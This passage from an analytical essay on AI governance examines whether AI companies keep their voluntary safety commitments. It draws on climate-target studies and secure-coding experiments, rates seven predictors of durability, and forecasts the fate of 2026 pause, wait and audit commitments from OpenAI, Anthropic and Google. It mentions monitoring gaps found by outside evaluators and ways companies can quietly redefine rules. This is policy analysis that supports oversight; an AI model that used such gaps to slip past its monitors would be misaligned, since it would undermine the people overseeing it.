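These are the only randomised experiments here that bear directly on whether people do promised safety work, and their results agree. But a paying customer asked for the security, and the freelancers had little reason to resist and no fixed deadline. An AI company that makes a safety promise is requesting the work from itself, so it can withdraw the request when the work threatens its launch date.

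### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Corporate climate targets resemble AI safety commitments in that companies choose them, announce them and report on their own progress. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The study found that 633 (61%) met their target, 88 (8.5%) missed it, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on it before they had to disclose the result.

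Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the companies whose targets disappeared. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that the airline's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention the old target. Finnair had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

A company can drop a target for a good reason, and some of the 320 replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues used reported emissions to check the dropped targets that covered a company's total emissions, and found that 63% of those companies would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies (28%) fell short, more than three times the share that openly failed.

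Companies faced almost no penalty for missing their targets, even though they had benefited from announcing them. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors to the failures, no rise in shareholder proposals on the environment, and almost no damage to environmental ratings. When the companies announced the targets, they had enjoyed better ratings and more favourable press coverage.

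Journalists covered only three of the 88 open failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the targets that vanished. Around the time of the articles about them, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did about 6% and 4% worse than expected. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest a company that admits a failure may suffer more than one that keeps quiet.

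Leading AI companies get far more attention than most of these firms, so people would probably notice if they dropped a famous promise. But the silent revisions in their safety frameworks show that they can still drop minor ones unnoticed.

### Seven possible predictors

Developers, critics and lawmakers have suggested many features that might help a safety commitment survive, and seven have at least some evidence to weigh. Each is rated "strong" if experiments or many cases support it despite the counterexamples, "suggestive" if the supporting cases have other plausible explanations, and "untested" if no known case isolates its effect.

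#### Precise wording

A vague promise is hard to keep because people may not know what it requires. OpenAI's staff couldn't work out how much computing power the Superalignment pledge entitled them to. Wang and colleagues' scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments, and ambiguous wording was a major reason. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it. The freelancers' outdated hashes also suggest that a client who asks only for something "secure" may get the weakest version.

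But writing things down in advance isn't enough. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 138 developers to write code for storing a password, and told about half of them to write a specification first. Those who had to write one scored 1.03 out of 7 on average, and the others 0.47. The researchers hadn't told either group that security mattered, and most people's specifications included only what they already knew. A safety framework has a similar weakness, because the company that has to follow it also writes it.

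Precise promises by AI developers have failed too. OpenAI missed the date it gave for Media Manager, and Anthropic removed a pause pledge that some of its staff had called very clear. Precision makes a broken promise easier to spot, which can encourage a company to keep the promise or to rewrite it before breaking it. The evidence is only suggestive.

#### Outside verification

Outsiders have found problems that companies missed or tolerated, such as gaps in OpenAI's monitoring found by METR and Redwood Research. In the climate study, companies that got more press coverage on greenhouse gases met more of their targets and dropped fewer. The coverage may have pushed companies to keep their targets, or companies that were doing well may have sought publicity.

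The value of outside review depends largely on what the reviewers check. The NewClimate Institute, a research group, points out that many companies with inadequate climate plans had outside approval for their targets. An organisation that approves a target confirms that the company has promised enough, but somebody still has to check whether it delivers. Similarly, an AI auditor who reviews only the text of a safety framework would not find out whether the company follows it.

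Verification also does little if the results arrive after the launch. The evidence is suggestive, and it supports checking completed work more strongly than approving plans.

#### A named owner who can stop a launch

A safety commitment should be more likely to survive if someone with no stake in the launch date can block the release. Microsoft's central security team had roughly this role after 2004. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

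Naming a person responsible for a safety commitment does not guarantee that the company will keep it, because the company can get someone else to sign off, as Thiokol did before the Challenger launch. Companies can also hold back a model without publicly naming the person who decided, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

No leading AI company is known to have given a safety official the power to block a launch that its chief executive wants. Whether this power predicts which commitments survive is therefore untested.

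#### A place before release

It matters whether a company makes safety work a condition of launch or lets it continue alongside the launch. The freelancers all delivered working pages because the client wouldn't accept anything else, and many fixed their password storage once the client required that too. In Yardim and colleagues' experiment, this final check worked even on people who had received no earlier instruction about security.

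The record in AI and ordinary software is consistent with the idea that commitments are more likely to survive when a launch depends on them. Microsoft's final security review could hold up a product. No launch depended on Superalignment's research, Media Manager, the text watermark or Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, and all of them slipped.

A company can still rush a safety check, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or bypass it, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India.

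Whether a product can ship without the safety work is the only predictor on the list with strong evidence. People are much more likely to do the work if it is required for release, but how well they do it depends on who sets the standard.

#### Low cost

Commitments that cost less should be easier to keep. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Securing model weights against well-equipped thieves is expensive, and it had the lowest average score, although this may be partly because companies keep their security measures secret.

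Naiakshina and colleagues found that freelancers accepted a €100 job less often when it mentioned secure storage. Of the 31 offered that version, 11 accepted, compared with 12 of the 18 offered a version that didn't mention security. At €200, most people accepted either version. One freelancer who had delivered plain-text passwords asked for another €20 to protect them.

Evidence from climate targets is mixed on whether harder commitments are less likely to survive. Companies in high-emission industries, where cuts are usually harder, met fewer of their targets and dropped more of them, but Jiang and colleagues found no link between a target's ambition and whether the company openly failed. Low cost doesn't guarantee that a commitment survives either. Half of the AI companies scored zero on rewards for people who report flaws, though such a programme costs far less than securing model weights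 and a company gains by publicising it.

Some expensive decisions have also gone the other way, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The verdict is suggestive.

#### Independence from rivals' conduct

A promise that lapses when a competitor behaves badly looks fragile, since some competitor usually will. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. (The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and is a frequent critic of these companies.)

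This is evidence that competition weakens commitments, but not that commitments last longer when they apply regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic's original pledge to pause came close to applying regardless, and Anthropic still removed it. A pledge with some allowance for competitors' actions might have lasted longer, though it would also have required less of the company.

A test would compare similar promises with and without such a clause when a rival releases something dangerous. No company is known to have invoked its clause at a launch, so the predictor is untested.

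#### A legal penalty

OpenAI left its text watermark unused until European law required it, which is the clearest sign that a legal duty can revive a neglected safeguard. The main developers have also mostly published system cards on time since California began requiring them in January 2026, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI and others were already publishing some on launch day in 2025.

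In the climate study, a smaller share of companies met their targets in countries that required them to disclose environmental information. There, 57% met their targets and 34% quietly dropped them, compared with 72% and 22% in countries without the requirement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it. They add that companies may report their results less accurately where no law applies, in which case the 72% would be too high. The countries also differ in other ways.

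These laws mostly required companies to disclose information, not to meet their targets. Penalizing a company for breaking its own promises has a similar flaw, since the company can avoid the penalty by promising less. Current American fines are also small for a large developer.

Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for harm its product caused even if it hadn't been careless or broken any promise, so it couldn't reduce what it owed by rewriting its safety framework. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing interest in the idea but warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

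The verdict on legal penalties is suggestive. They seem more useful when the law itself says what a company must do.

### Three promises from 2026

A list like this is useful only if it yields predictions that could turn out to be false. The table applies the list to one recent promise each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI requires staff to pause a training run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, with an exception for safety work. Google signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. The Future of Life Institute had recommended an independent audit to Google DeepMind in July, two months before Google signed.

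| Feature | Evidence | OpenAI's pause rule | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Google's outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Suggestive | Yes | Partly: Anthropic judges what is "much more capable" | No |
| Outside verification | Suggestive | Partly: METR is assessing OpenAI's monitoring | Possible: METR has staff inside Anthropic | Yes, but Google can choose the evaluator |
| Named owner who can stop the work | Untested | Staff can, but none is named | None named | None named |
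| Work can't proceed until the promise is met | Strong | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Low cost | Suggestive | If false alarms are rare | Only if rivals are not close | If the evaluator's access is narrow |
| Independent of rivals | Untested | No condition reported | No condition reported | No condition reported |
| Legal penalty | Suggestive | Only if it is in OpenAI's legal framework | Only if it is in Anthropic's legal framework | None under the accord |

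OpenAI's rule looks the most durable. It gives staff a specific limit of 30 minutes, and it stops the run by default, so anyone who wants to continue has to produce evidence. The prediction in the list is that the rule will still be in force at the end of 2027. If it weakens, the most likely reason is that OpenAI has changed what counts as an alert, because frequent false alarms would make the rule expensive. The prediction would be wrong if OpenAI dropped the rule or lengthened the limit, or if evaluators found that staff routinely let runs continue after unexplained alerts.

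Anthropic's two-week wait is short, and it also blocks the next step. But it is most burdensome when a rival has just caught up, which is when Anthropic will be keenest to use its best model. If the list is right, Anthropic will observe the wait for its next big improvement and then loosen it, probably by widening the exception for safety work or by deciding that a new model isn't much more capable than the last. If Anthropic still applies the full 14 days at the end of 2027, and has done so at least once when a competitor was level or ahead, the list gives too much weight to the burden of keeping a commitment.

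Google can satisfy the accord with fairly little effort by negotiating narrow access for its evaluator. The list implies that Google will have an outside evaluator by the end of 2027 but won't make a launch wait for that evaluator's findings. It would count against the list if Google had no evaluator by then, because a promise that was public and easy to keep would have failed. It would also count against the list if Google postponed a major release because its evaluator needed more time, since a vague promise that doesn't require evaluation before release would have proved stronger than the list implies.

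Outsiders may not be able to check all of this, because a company could quietly redefine an alert or a "much more capable" model and still appear to have kept its promise. To test these predictions, they would need companies to publish how often each rule applied and what happened when it did.

### Few companies and easy promises

The list is based on a small number of companies, and many of the cases that suggested its features were also used to judge them. Seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, far more than the number of AI safety promises anyone has followed closely. With so few cases, almost any pattern could be a coincidence. Most of the examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they publish more and partly because more of their former employees have spoken to journalists.

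Nobody has published a randomised experiment on AI developers' safety promises. A developer could run a small one by choosing half of its minor releases at random and making a particular test a condition of launch for those releases only. It would then learn whether staff completed the test more often when launch depended on it, and whether they found more problems.

The list may also leave out the most important feature, a company's culture. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about companies' culture. Mowshowitz agrees that determined people can game any rule, though he thinks rules and laws matter too. Culture might explain why two companies with similar policies behave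 differently. But outsiders can't easily measure it, and a company can claim to have a good culture more easily than it can claim to have met a deadline.

The promises most likely to survive may be the least useful. For example, companies that generated no images received full scores for the promise to mark generated images. Suppose, for illustration, that an easy promise has a 95% chance of surviving and would lower a risk by one unit, while a harder promise has a 40% chance and would lower it by ten. On average, the harder promise lowers the risk by four units and the easy one by 0.95. The comparison changes if people rely on the harder promise and take fewer precautions of their own, because they are then worse off when it fails.
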